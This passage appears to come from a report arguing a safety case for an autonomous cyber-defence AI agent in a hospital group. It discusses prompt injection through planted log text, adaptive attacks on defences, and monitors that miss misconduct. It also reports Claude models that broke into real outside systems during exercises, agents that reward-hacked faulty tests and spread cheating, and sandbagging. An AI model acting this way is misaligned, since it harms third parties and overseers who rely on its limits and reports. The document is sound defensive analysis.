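Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) go further in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by restricting the order of a defence agent's steps. Their system, C-MADF, learns from old records which network events cause which others, then uses this to map the stages of an investigation and the permitted moves between them. For example, the map has no move from the first alert straight to "threat mitigated", so the agent has to collect evidence first.

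Two trained programs then evaluate the permitted moves. Training rewards one mainly for stopping threats and the other mainly for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. If their evaluations differ too much, the system refers the decision to a person. The system is less strict about moves in parts of the map where it has low confidence. These moves remain available but lead to closer monitoring and may be referred to a person.

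Because the map is finite, a program could check properties of every route through it. Zhang and colleagues give the example that whenever uncertainty is high, the system eventually refers the case to a person. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a referral a week later would satisfy this property. They also describe a version with a time limit and a minimum probability, which a hospital would need.

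Zhang and colleagues say they have not done this exhaustive check. They call their analysis "verification-aligned" and say it bounds how often violations occur, under assumptions about the attacker and the accuracy of the learned map. Even a complete check would cover the map and not the real network. They also assume that the attacker can't tamper with the defence software and that at least one data source stays trustworthy.

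If each step has at most a probability ρ of being a move that the true map would forbid, then T steps contain at most ρT such moves on average. Suppose ρ is 1% and the hospital's agent takes ten steps in each of its 12 daily incidents. This bound then allows an average of 1.2 forbidden moves a day, or 438 a year. Most would probably do little harm, but the bound alone can't support a claim of one serious wrong action a year.

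In tests on a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, C-MADF raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless cases, against 8.4% to 11.2% for three other systems. Without the causal model, its rate rose to 59.4%. These figures measure how well the system distinguished attacks from harmless activity in laboratory recordings, not how its containment actions would affect a working network. Zhang and colleagues do not present them as evidence that it is ready for use.

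They also prove that adding a check that can only veto disruptive actions never increases the rate of mistaken ones if conditions stay the same. The same reasoning applies to the hospital's caps and protected list, although a veto can also block a correct action. It doesn't apply to automatic release, which can itself cause harm by reconnecting a computer.

### Why a useful defender needs wide permissions

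Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task requires. This is hard to apply to the hospital's agent, which may have to isolate any office computer. Nobody knows beforehand which one an intruder will choose, so the agent's task seems to require access to all of them. This conflicts with the joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced with allied agencies in May, which opposes broad or unrestricted access for agents. Eddy reports that CISA's December guidance on intrusions by AI agents calls for both faster containment and tighter access controls, which creates the same tension.

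Turner reports that the NCSC's strongest arrangement for high-risk work is an isolated, disconnected environment with the tools and information already loaded. That suits an agent analysing a suspicious file, but an agent defending live machines has to connect to them. The NCSC accepts that agents which interact with many systems have a larger "blast radius", the range of things they could damage, and it counts every login available to an agent as part of that radius.

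The hospital can reduce that range by limiting how long the agent's access lasts. The NCSC recommends logins that expire as soon as is workable, and suggests that a proxy could add them to the agent's requests without revealing them to it. If each of the 12 daily incidents gives the agent access to 40 devices for one hour, it has 480 device-hours of access a day. That is 99.5% less than the 96,000 it would have with permanent access to all 4,000 devices.

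Something still has to decide which 40 devices the agent can access. If a program grants access based on the agent's description of the incident, the agent in effect sets its own limits. If an analyst grants it, ransomware may spread beyond those 40 devices while the agent waits. The group could instead have detection tools outside the agent's control grant it access to each device that triggers an alert. This is probably the best of the three options, but the agent couldn't act against an intruder the tools miss.

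### Permitted steps with effects nobody listed

Even narrow permissions can allow actions that are harmful in combination. Suppose radiologists read scans on four office computers. The agent isn't allowed to isolate the scan server, but it may isolate office computers, up to a cap of five isolations an hour. It could therefore isolate all four computers, with every command passing the gateway, and nobody could read scans even though the server was still running.

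Disconnecting machines one at a time to see what stops working, the test described earlier, would take about four weeks of continuous work for all 4,000 devices at ten minutes each. Testing every combination is impractical, because the pairs alone number about eight million and would take 152 years, and the radiology example involves a combination of four machines.

At Level 2, an analyst who has approved three isolations in radiology may well question the fourth. At Level 3, she may notice that the scan requests have stopped. At Level 4, nobody is present to see the pattern. According to a summary by ICAEW, the accountancy body, an AI Security Institute incident report rates human vigilance above technical barriers where agents are more capable. If so, technical limits will be a poor substitute for people where a Level 4 safety case relies on those limits most.

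The group can improve its chances by limiting the agent's effects as well as its individual steps. It might require at least two of the four radiology computers to stay connected. That rule would work for the combinations of steps people have anticipated. For the rest, a separate monitor could check every minute that staff are still opening records and scans. If a service stops, the monitor would halt the agent and reverse its actions from the past hour, which could restore the service within the ten minutes the group allows.

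That monitor doesn't need a list of dangerous combinations, but it can't easily distinguish a service stopped by the agent from one stopped by an intruder. An intruder who learned how the monitor worked could shut down one service to make the hospital reconnect every computer the agent had rightly isolated.

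## Arguing that an attacker cannot turn the agent against its owner

A safety case for a car or a reactor deals mainly with accidents, but a defence agent also faces attackers who can deliberately create the conditions it handles worst. An attacker can buy the same product, practise against it, and then send the hospital group the inputs that worked. The safety case therefore can't assume that inputs are trustworthy, and has to argue that hostile inputs can't cause a serious wrong action.

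An attacker might plant text that the agent obeys, behave in ways that the agent misjudges, or stage harmless activity that gets the agent to shut down the hospital's own services.

### Text that the agent reads as instructions

Prompt injection means placing text where a language model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that language models are vulnerable to this because they process commands and data as a single stream. A defence agent is exposed because its job includes reading logs, and anyone on the internet can add text to those logs. For example, if somebody tries to log in to the hospital's website with an invented username, the log records that username and the agent later reads it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds that decoys, the fake files and machines that defenders set up to attract intruders, increase the exposure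 if intruders can write to them.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted text in synthetic attack logs and asked GPT-4o-mini to classify the events, summarise them or recommend a response. They counted an attempt as successful if the model labelled the attack harmless, omitted it, played it down or recommended doing nothing.

| Defence | Average success | False claim of authority, when classifying | Forged log endings or notes, when summarising |
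|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% |
| Label log fields as untrusted data | 17.3% | 15% | 75% |
| Label them and remove suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 22% | 27% |
| Label them and allow only set answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% |

The defence with the best average did worse than phrase removal in both of the right-hand columns, though the gaps are close to the margin of error. Direct orders to ignore previous instructions never got an attack classified as harmless, so a vendor who tests only those will find nothing wrong. The model tested, GPT-4o-mini, is old and had no tools. Every successful manipulation made the model overlook an attack, which is a bigger problem for the group's claim about total losses than for its limit on serious wrong actions.

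*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that could issue commands, which the test system intercepted before they ran. Shah planted 32 instructions in cloud logs, many disguised as official repair procedures, and tested each one five times on every model. When the agents had permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

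That zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the 160 trials repeat 32 instructions. By the 3/n rule, 32 clean results only show that the rate is below about 9%, even for attacks like these. Sonnet also noticed the planted text in 72% of trials but issued some other dangerous command in 19%.

Shah found that telling the agents to report their findings and fix nothing cut the rate at which they obeyed the attacker's instructions to below 2% for seven of the eight models, but Llama still obeyed in 30% of trials. A hospital that wants an agent to work at Level 1 should therefore remove the agent's permission to act as well as telling it not to. Of the commercial filters Shah tested, Microsoft's caught only one of the 32 instructions and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same text outside a log.

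Cleaning the logs before the agent reads them may work better. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* describes an automated attack on agents that keep computer systems running, and a defence that cleans the data they read. According to a summary in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the attack steered agents into compromising their own systems, and cleaning blocked it without harming normal performance. The defence relies on the data having a fixed structure in which user-written text matters little. That is true of most server logs but not of a suspicious email, where the sender's words are the evidence.

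### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Pandey and Bhujang, and Shah, used attacks that were fixed in advance, so their figures show how the defences perform against an attacker who doesn't learn from failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks redesigned for each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attack success near zero, but the redesigned attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Against two defences that emphasise the user's real instructions, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with over 500 entrants, people beat the defence in every scenario.

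*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker, which made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but an ordinary program that checked the model's output before releasing it leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts.

This supports putting limits in the hospital's gateway, outside the model. It doesn't solve the problem of judgement, because a program can search for a known password but has no list of every unwarranted isolation.

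### Situations that a trained agent misjudges

An adversarial input is designed to make a trained model respond wrongly. It need not contain words, so agents trained by reinforcement learning are vulnerable too. An attacker can produce such inputs by falsifying data, or simply by moving through the network in a way the agent handles badly.

In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) built an attacker of the latter kind. A small language model planned an attack, another turned the plan into a program, and the planner learned from how well the program did against the defence agent. They trained a separate attacker for each of five defence agents. Four of the agents played CAGE 4, a later challenge in the CAGE series, and their losses were on average about seven times as large as against the standard scripted attacker. The fifth agent's score, in the Cyberwheel simulator, fell from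 4,575 to 36. One attacker learned to abandon a machine after repeated failures, in case it was a decoy.

Masukawa and colleagues also trained attackers by conventional reinforcement learning, but these attackers raised the four CAGE 4 agents' losses by only 36% on average. One agent lost 941 points against the standard script, 315 against the conventional attacker and 2,242 against the language-model attacker. A vendor who had used only the conventional attacker as an adaptive opponent for this agent could have reported that adaptive opponents posed no extra danger.

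The defence agents were not retrained and tested again. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) proposes retraining when attackers gain new abilities, such as flooding a service with traffic. BAE's work on CAGE 2 suggests retraining can help against the kind of search used in training. None of these scores applies to the hospital's language-model agent, but the method of attack might work on it, because anyone with a copy of the agent can practise attacking it.

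### Provoking the agent into an outage

An attacker who can't reach the patient records may still be able to make the agent cut people off from them. No published experiment appears to have measured how often this works against a defence agent. The closest evidence is Shah's control test, which used ordinary logs with nothing planted in them. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of those trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. An attacker might therefore only need to cause a routine error to make such an agent issue a dangerous command.

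The hospital's own rule for acting also becomes unsafe. In the earlier example, about 4% of alerts were real (1.8 true and 40 false), and isolating an office computer was worthwhile above 1%. Now suppose an intruder makes 400 healthy office computers look infected. The chance that an alert is real falls to 1.8 / 441.8, or 0.4%, so isolation is no longer worthwhile. If the agent still assumes 4%, it will disconnect 440 healthy computers at a cost of £220,000 to save about £89,000. If it correctly stops isolating, the intruder still gains, because the two infected machines stay connected.

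A cap of five isolations an hour limits the damage, but it also lets the intruder use up the allowance with staged alarms and then begin the real attack.

Staged alarms also expose a loophole in the main claim. The group counts an action as unwarranted if there was no attack, but when alarms are staged there is an attack, just not on the machines the agent isolates. The definition should include isolating a healthy machine, even if an attacker provoked it. Otherwise the count would omit the outages that attackers cause most deliberately.

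### The Binance theft

Hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, and Binance froze about $2.85 billion of it, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the company's account. A fake recruiter persuaded an engineer to download an "assignment" containing malicious code. On 20 October the attacker used the engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the computers of two colleagues who worked on the systems that hold customers' money. Nine days later, the attacker launched the theft from one colleague's computer, using credentials stolen from the other.

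Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hack was new because of the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The rest was familiar: a poisoned download, a false recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal says. His company sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has an interest in how people see the case, but the published sequence of events supports him.

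Press accounts do not establish whether the attacker fooled the tool with planted text or used the engineer's access to it, and nothing in them suggests that it was a defence agent. The theft therefore cannot be used to estimate how often prompt injection succeeds, but it does show that an internal AI tool can become a route from one employee's computer to another's. The hospital's agent can reach 4,000 devices, so the safety case has to list everyone who can give it instructions and what an intruder could do from each of their computers. Binance rebuilt its tool and the controls on access to it after the theft.

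The analysts' computers belong on that list too. An intruder who controls one could approve the agent's proposals, and the log would show that a person had approved them. Approval for a clinical server should therefore come from a separate device, such as a phone that the agent and the office network can't reach.

### Why an average error rate is not enough

An attacker can use the most effective input every time, however rare it was in testing, as with the unusual login pattern described earlier. In Pandey and Bhujang's results, the defence that was strongest on average let through 11.8% of attempts, but an attacker who knew to forge log endings or notes when targeting a summarising model would have succeeded 38% of the time.

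An attacker can also keep trying. If a method works on average once in n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success reaches 95% after about 3n attempts, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule. A planted line that works once in a thousand times would need about 3,000 attempts, and a computer can send 3,000 log entries in minutes. An error rate of one in a thousand, which would produce about 22 errors in an ordinary year of 21,900 decisions, could therefore let this attacker succeed within hours.

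### Evidence that can replace the average

Since the safety case can't give a reliable probability that an attack will succeed, it can instead report how much effort testers put into attacking the agent. For example, it might state that four testers, with a copy of the agent and its instructions, revised their attacks for twenty days and never got it to isolate a clinical server without approval. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with knowledge of the defence's design and ample computing power, and the hospital's testers should have both.

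The testers' failure to turn the agent against its owner is good evidence only if they are skilled at such attacks. One check is to give them a version of the agent with a deliberate weakness. If they miss it, their twenty days without a successful attack on the real agent are weak evidence that it is secure. The result also goes out of date when somebody publishes a better attack.

An argument based on how the agent is built lasts longer. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security agent whose model can only choose from a fixed list of intentions. Ordinary software turns the choice into a command from a template and checks each detail before sending it. The model doesn't write commands, so text planted by an attacker can't make it write a new one. Planted text might still make the model choose a permitted action against the wrong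 machine, so the safety case needs more than this design to cover actions that could do serious damage.

One safeguard could be independent confirmation, meaning evidence from a source the attacker doesn't control. Before disabling the account of a doctor who seems to have logged in from abroad, the gateway could check the door records or have somebody telephone her. Suppose an attacker can fake the foreign login every time but the door record only once in 20. About five out of 100 staged alarms would then lead to a disabled account, compared with all 100 if the second source were just a copy of the login log.

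Confirmation takes time, during which a real attack may spread, and it lets an intruder who controls the second source block a correct action. The group could reasonably skip confirmation for an office computer, where a mistake costs £500, and require it for a clinical server.

### What a person's approval blocked

| Attack | At Level 2, approval can block | At Level 3 | At Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
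| Planted instruction to act | A proposal that makes no sense to somebody who knows the hospital | The action takes effect before anyone judges it | The action stands until a timer or the review ends it |
| Planted text that hides an attack | Nothing, because the agent proposes nothing | The same gap | The same gap, with nobody else watching |
| Behaviour the agent misjudges | Wrong actions, but not missed ones | The attacker can repeat the trick until somebody sees the pattern | The attacker can repeat it all night |
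| Staged alarms | Needless isolations, while analysts keep up | Isolations up to the cap | Isolations up to the cap, hour after hour |
| Stolen control of the agent | Its commands, unless the intruder also controls an analyst's device | Only what the gateway refuses | Only what the gateway refuses |

In the second row, approval doesn't help even at Level 2. Analysts have to find hidden attacks another way, such as by checking a random sample of the alerts the agent dismissed, using the original logs rather than the agent's summary.

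In the other rows, approval helps, but less than the catch rate from ordinary testing implies. A planted instruction can include a plausible reason written for the analyst as well as the agent. GPT-4o resisted one of Shah's obvious instructions in all five trials, but in all five it obeyed a disguised one that cited an invented procedure number. A tired analyst might find that number convincing too. An attacker who can stage forty alarms in an hour can also create a surge, during which analysts in the earlier example stopped only 40% of wrong proposals. The safety case should therefore assume a 40% catch rate for deliberate attacks. Five or six out of nine serious wrong proposals would then get through, even at Level 2.

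## Arguing that the agent will keep to its task

Even without interference from an attacker, an agent can do harm by pursuing its goal in a way nobody intended. Lohn and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only goal is to "keep malware off of all systems", which it can achieve by switching every system off. They add that an agent has to weigh conflicting goals, such as limiting data loss and keeping services running. A very narrow goal prevents some surprises, but it also prevents the agent from finding new defences, which is part of the reason for using an agent.

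A hospital could make the same mistake by telling its agent to clear every alert within ten minutes, because the quickest way is to turn the alerts off. Earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring is called reward hacking.

### How scoring changes a defender

The goal of an agent trained by reinforcement learning is to maximise its score. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained defenders under several scoring schemes in two simulators, with 25 training runs for each scheme and 1,000 test games for each trained agent. They judged every agent by the same measure, separate from the training scores, which was the largest number of computers the attacker held during each turn.

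Most simulators use a detailed reward scheme that deducts points for many events. In the simulator Yawning Titan, agents trained on such a scheme lost an average of 6.2 computers. Agents that earned a point whenever the whole network was clean lost 2.7. Agents penalised only when the attacker held every computer did worst, losing 10.3, because an improving agent rarely loses the whole network and so gets little feedback to learn from.

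The results from a version of CAGE 2 were more mixed.

| Result in CAGE 2 | Standard detailed scoring | A point for a clean network |
|---|---|---|
| Computers compromised, on average | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Computers compromised, in the worst 5% of cases | 2.02 | 3.11 |
| Times per game the attacker gained higher privileges on enterprise computers | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Times per game the attacker disrupted the critical server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

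Bates and colleagues conclude that simple scoring produces more effective agents with lower risk. The first and third rows support this, but the other two do not. A hospital would care most about the last row, where the agent with simple scoring let the attacker disrupt the critical server about nine times as often.

The reward, a point for a clean network, is very close to the goal, "keep malware off all systems". It worked in the two simulators partly because neither let the agent disconnect or switch off a computer. An agent with those options might earn every point by disconnecting or switching off all the computers.

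### Steering a trained defender

Operators' priorities can change during an attack, and retraining takes too long. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, adjust the agent while it runs. A trained agent gives each possible action a probability. Their method calculates a second set of probabilities, which favours actions that protect whatever the operator has chosen, and blends the two:

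final probability = (1 − α) × trained probability + α × operator's probability

At α = 0 the agent behaves as trained, and at α = 1 it follows only the operator's priority. Mujtaba and colleagues tested this in CAGE 2 after adding servers that the agent earned no points for protecting. The table shows the results on a network of 16 computers when the operator's priority was confidentiality.

| Method | Steps that served the priority | Score on the original task (best is 0) |
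|---|---|---|
| Watch and do nothing | 0% | −3,199 |
| Trained agent, α = 0 | 0% | −588 |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 53% | −991 |
| Operator's priority only, α = 1 | 100% | −3,648 |
| Switch to α = 1 only when a priority server is hit | 52% | −970 |
| Retrain with a large bonus for the priority | 90% | −723 |

The trained agent ignored the added servers. At α = 1, it protected them but did worse at its original task than an agent that only watched.

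Retraining has the best results in the table, but it worked much less well on larger networks. When the priority was availability, the share of steps that served it fell from 89% with 16 computers to 6% with 46. Blending kept its share, but did poorly on the original task. At α = 0.5 on the larger network, the agent scored −11,627 on that task, against −8,343 for watching. The hospital group has 4,000 devices, so it can't assume that either method would work at its scale. The availability measure also counts only attacker damage that the agent prevented or repaired. It does not count services the agent stopped by itself, which the group's main claim limits.

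The hospital's agent is given its goal as text, so neither study applies to it directly. But they suggest that the text should specify what has to keep working and what to do when the aims conflict. For example, it could read, "Contain the attack and keep the five listed services running. If you cannot do both, stop and hand over to an analyst."

### Arguing that the agent is unable to do serious harm

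Even a well-written goal does not determine how the agent will pursue it. An inability argument would avoid that question, because an agent that can't do serious harm is safe however it behaves. *Safety case template for frontier AI* contrasts inability arguments with control arguments, which rely on safeguards, and trustworthiness arguments, which rely on the model's conduct.

The template, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the UK institute, builds the inability argument in three steps:

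1. List the ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. One example is a non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The author starts with the easiest, since a model that fails at those will probably fail at harder ones.
2. Turn each into tasks that testers can set, usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The author has to show that these tasks are good stand-ins for real attacks.
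3. Test the model on the tasks, alone or with people, and show that it does not lift an attacker to the skill of the next tier up.

This scheme doesn't cover new kinds of attack, because nobody can write the tasks for them in advance. The template relies on monitoring after release to find such attacks.

The AI Security Institute says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's results approach the danger threshold. The tests may understate what the model can do, and the model may be deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. The institute expects developers to need other arguments as well for stronger models.

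Some models have now passed that point. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a design checked by security reviewers and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts and an infrastructure fault stopped the 12th, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes give 95% confidence that its success rate on this network is at least 78%.

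The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

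These conditions matter less to an inability argument than they might seem to, because that argument must hold without safeguards. A defence agent also works inside the network with its own logins, which gives it a much bigger head start than any setup error would. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out its "Critical" level, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

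Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict the institute's result, because the institute's network was a different target, but a safety case that treated Irregular's finding as proof of inability would have been wrong.

The hospital group could still argue that the agent is unable to attack a network if it chose a weaker model. That may be sensible for routine work such as blocking addresses. However, tracing an intruder's route takes much the same knowledge as breaking in, so a model too weak to attack a network will probably also miss some of what a strong attacker does. With a strong model, the safety case has to rest on the limits the gateway enforces and on the agent's conduct.

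### Recklessness without concealment

The best evidence on whether an agent will keep to its task comes from tests that went wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told to attack a fictional target and that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

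In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had misbehaved. They reasoned with bias, interpreting the evidence in whatever way favoured carrying on, and they acted recklessly, pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what the models had done and no goal beyond the assigned task. A safety case that covers only hidden motives would therefore miss this kind of failure.

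The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly acknowledged that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the environment was real changed what the model wrote but had little effect on what it did. Telling the model outright that the system was live stopped the planned action, although in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

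Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. In reruns, it engaged with the company's system 69% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when the system displayed a notice refusing access, and to zero when the operator prohibited it. Operators should therefore state what is out of bounds in the agent's instructions, rather than rely on the agent to work that out from its surroundings.

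In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete. It tried to abort, but the abort command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into an outside party's machine. A defence agent needs a way to give up, and the group has to test that it works.

Wrong information about the internet does not explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

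All these models were running without their usual safeguards, in exercises where their task was to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A defence agent's situation is somewhere between those exercises and ordinary use. Its task is to defend, but it constantly works with intruders' tools and traces, and it can shut systems down.

### What this does to test evidence

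Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed behaviour this severe. The company had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. It has since built one, in which Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

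These rates are hard to interpret. An automated tester was trying to provoke the models, which pushes the rates up. In every harmful run, the model also correctly treated the situation as fake in some way, so the rates don't measure how often the same model would act recklessly in a situation it took to be real.

For the hospital group, the doubt applies in both directions. The agent may behave differently on a test network because it recognises the test, and it may behave badly on the live network because it mistakes a real incident for an exercise. Suppose it oversteps its task in 0.1% of the incidents it takes to be real and in 30% of those it takes to be exercises. If it mistakes only 1% of live incidents for exercises, its overall rate is

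0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 0.4%

At 12 incidents a day, the agent would overstep about 17 times a year, and 13 of those would come from the rare misjudgements. A tester who measured only the first rate would expect about four.

The group can test whether the agent behaves differently when it thinks it is in an exercise by running each incident twice, once with details that suggest an exercise and once with details that suggest a live system. If the agent oversteps equally rarely in both, its behaviour probably doesn't depend on that belief. The group should also instruct the agent to treat every system as live, including those on the test network.

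### Cheating that spreads between agents

A large organisation might run many defence agents that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when one agent in such a group cheats. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

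Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where the record had no such marks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. Of the agents who saw a cheat in the record, 34% cheated too, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labelled "rejected". Warnings from honest agents worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record already contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

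The behaviour varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. By the 3/n rule, its rate of cheating in that situation is below about 4%. Vaid also cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about related models.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. But something similar could happen in a hospital. Suppose each site has its own agent and all the agents read a shared log of past incidents. One agent stops a stream of alerts by making the detector less sensitive, and the ticket system marks the incident "resolved". The log now shows the other agents a way to close a difficult incident that appears to have been approved.

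The group should therefore remove bad methods from the shared log, because marking them as rejected is not enough. It should also start a fresh agent for each incident. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents without that history. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. Testing each agent alone would not reveal these effects, so the agents need to be tested as a group.

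### What monitoring and behavioural tests can show

Developers rely heavily on monitoring programs to catch misconduct. The safeguards OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra include monitoring everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an evaluation of its conduct that can block internal use. Anthropic checked whether two of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents.

| Model in the incident | Review afterwards, with the model's reasoning | The same review, without the reasoning | Automatic check before each action |
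|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Would have blocked 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% | Not reported | Would have blocked 55% |
| Internal research model | Caught it, but probably only because the model itself mentioned the harm | Flagged nothing | Would have blocked 7% |

In the first incident, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated, but in the third, the reasoning was the only evidence of the model's misbehaviour. A hospital should therefore run the review both with and without the model's reasoning, and investigate if either raises an alarm.

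The 7% in the last column is especially worrying for defence agents. Anthropic suspects that the check let most of the actions through because they looked like a normal security exercise, which it was instructed to allow. A hospital's monitor would have to let the agent isolate machines and disable accounts, since that is the agent's job, and an unwarranted isolation looks much like a warranted one. Anthropic's newer monitors caught these incidents reliably, but they block attempts to leave a test environment, which are easier to recognise than bad judgement.

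Asking the agent about its conduct is less reliable. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators would not read the reply.

Behavioural tests can give a usable estimate of how often an agent will overstep its limits if they target the situations where it is likely to do so. The incidents suggest that the danger arises when an agent can't finish its task within its limits. Suppose that happens in 1% of the hospital's incidents, or about 44 a year. If testers set 300 different impossible incidents and the agent stops and hands over every time, the 3/n rule puts its rate of overstepping in such incidents below 1%, or less than one overstep every two years. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real incidents and the agent does not treat them as exercises.

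Small differences in such tests deserve attention. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on conduct, but staff found it much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the practice a mistake. A hospital could easily make a similar mistake if it let its analysts choose between two agents based on how pleasant each was to use during a month's trial.

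### Why Level 4 depends on conduct most

The higher the Level, the broader the task:

- Level 1: "Advise whether to isolate this computer."
- Level 2: "Propose a response to this alert."
- Level 3: "Contain this incident."
- Level 4: "Keep the network safe until morning."

The first instruction gives the agent almost no room to act outside its task. The last one covers any action the agent's logins allow and has no natural end. It is also the most likely to become impossible to carry out, because no agent can keep a network perfectly safe. If nobody were watching, the agent would have to notice by itself that it had gone too far.

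An agent is less likely to keep to its task when the task is long. When Anthropic reminded Claude Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. A night shift could involve hundreds of turns. The gateway could repeat the limits with every reply it sends to the agent, which is easy and probably worthwhile, but the model continued in one rerun in ten even straight after the reminder.

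Several of the safety case's other assumptions also depend on how the agent behaves, so the evidence for them weakens too if it strays from its task. Test results carry over to the hospital only if the agent behaves there as it did in testing. The gateway's tests show that it refuses forbidden commands, but they don't show that it would withstand a strong model's prolonged attempts to get past it.

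The most practical remedy is to give the agent a smaller task. Its orders could be to isolate office computers that show signs of ransomware, up to the cap, and to wake an analyst for anything else, rather than to keep the network safe until morning. Testers can cover the smaller task far more thoroughly, and it is easy to recognise when the agent oversteps it. However, a playbook could do much of the same work.

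## Reviewing the case, raising the autonomy level and withdrawing approval

A safety case has no effect until somebody accepts or rejects it. The hospital group's board will make that decision, advised by a reviewer who took no part in writing the case. The reviewer should ask whether the writers chose their conclusion before they looked for evidence.

### Arguing towards a conclusion already reached

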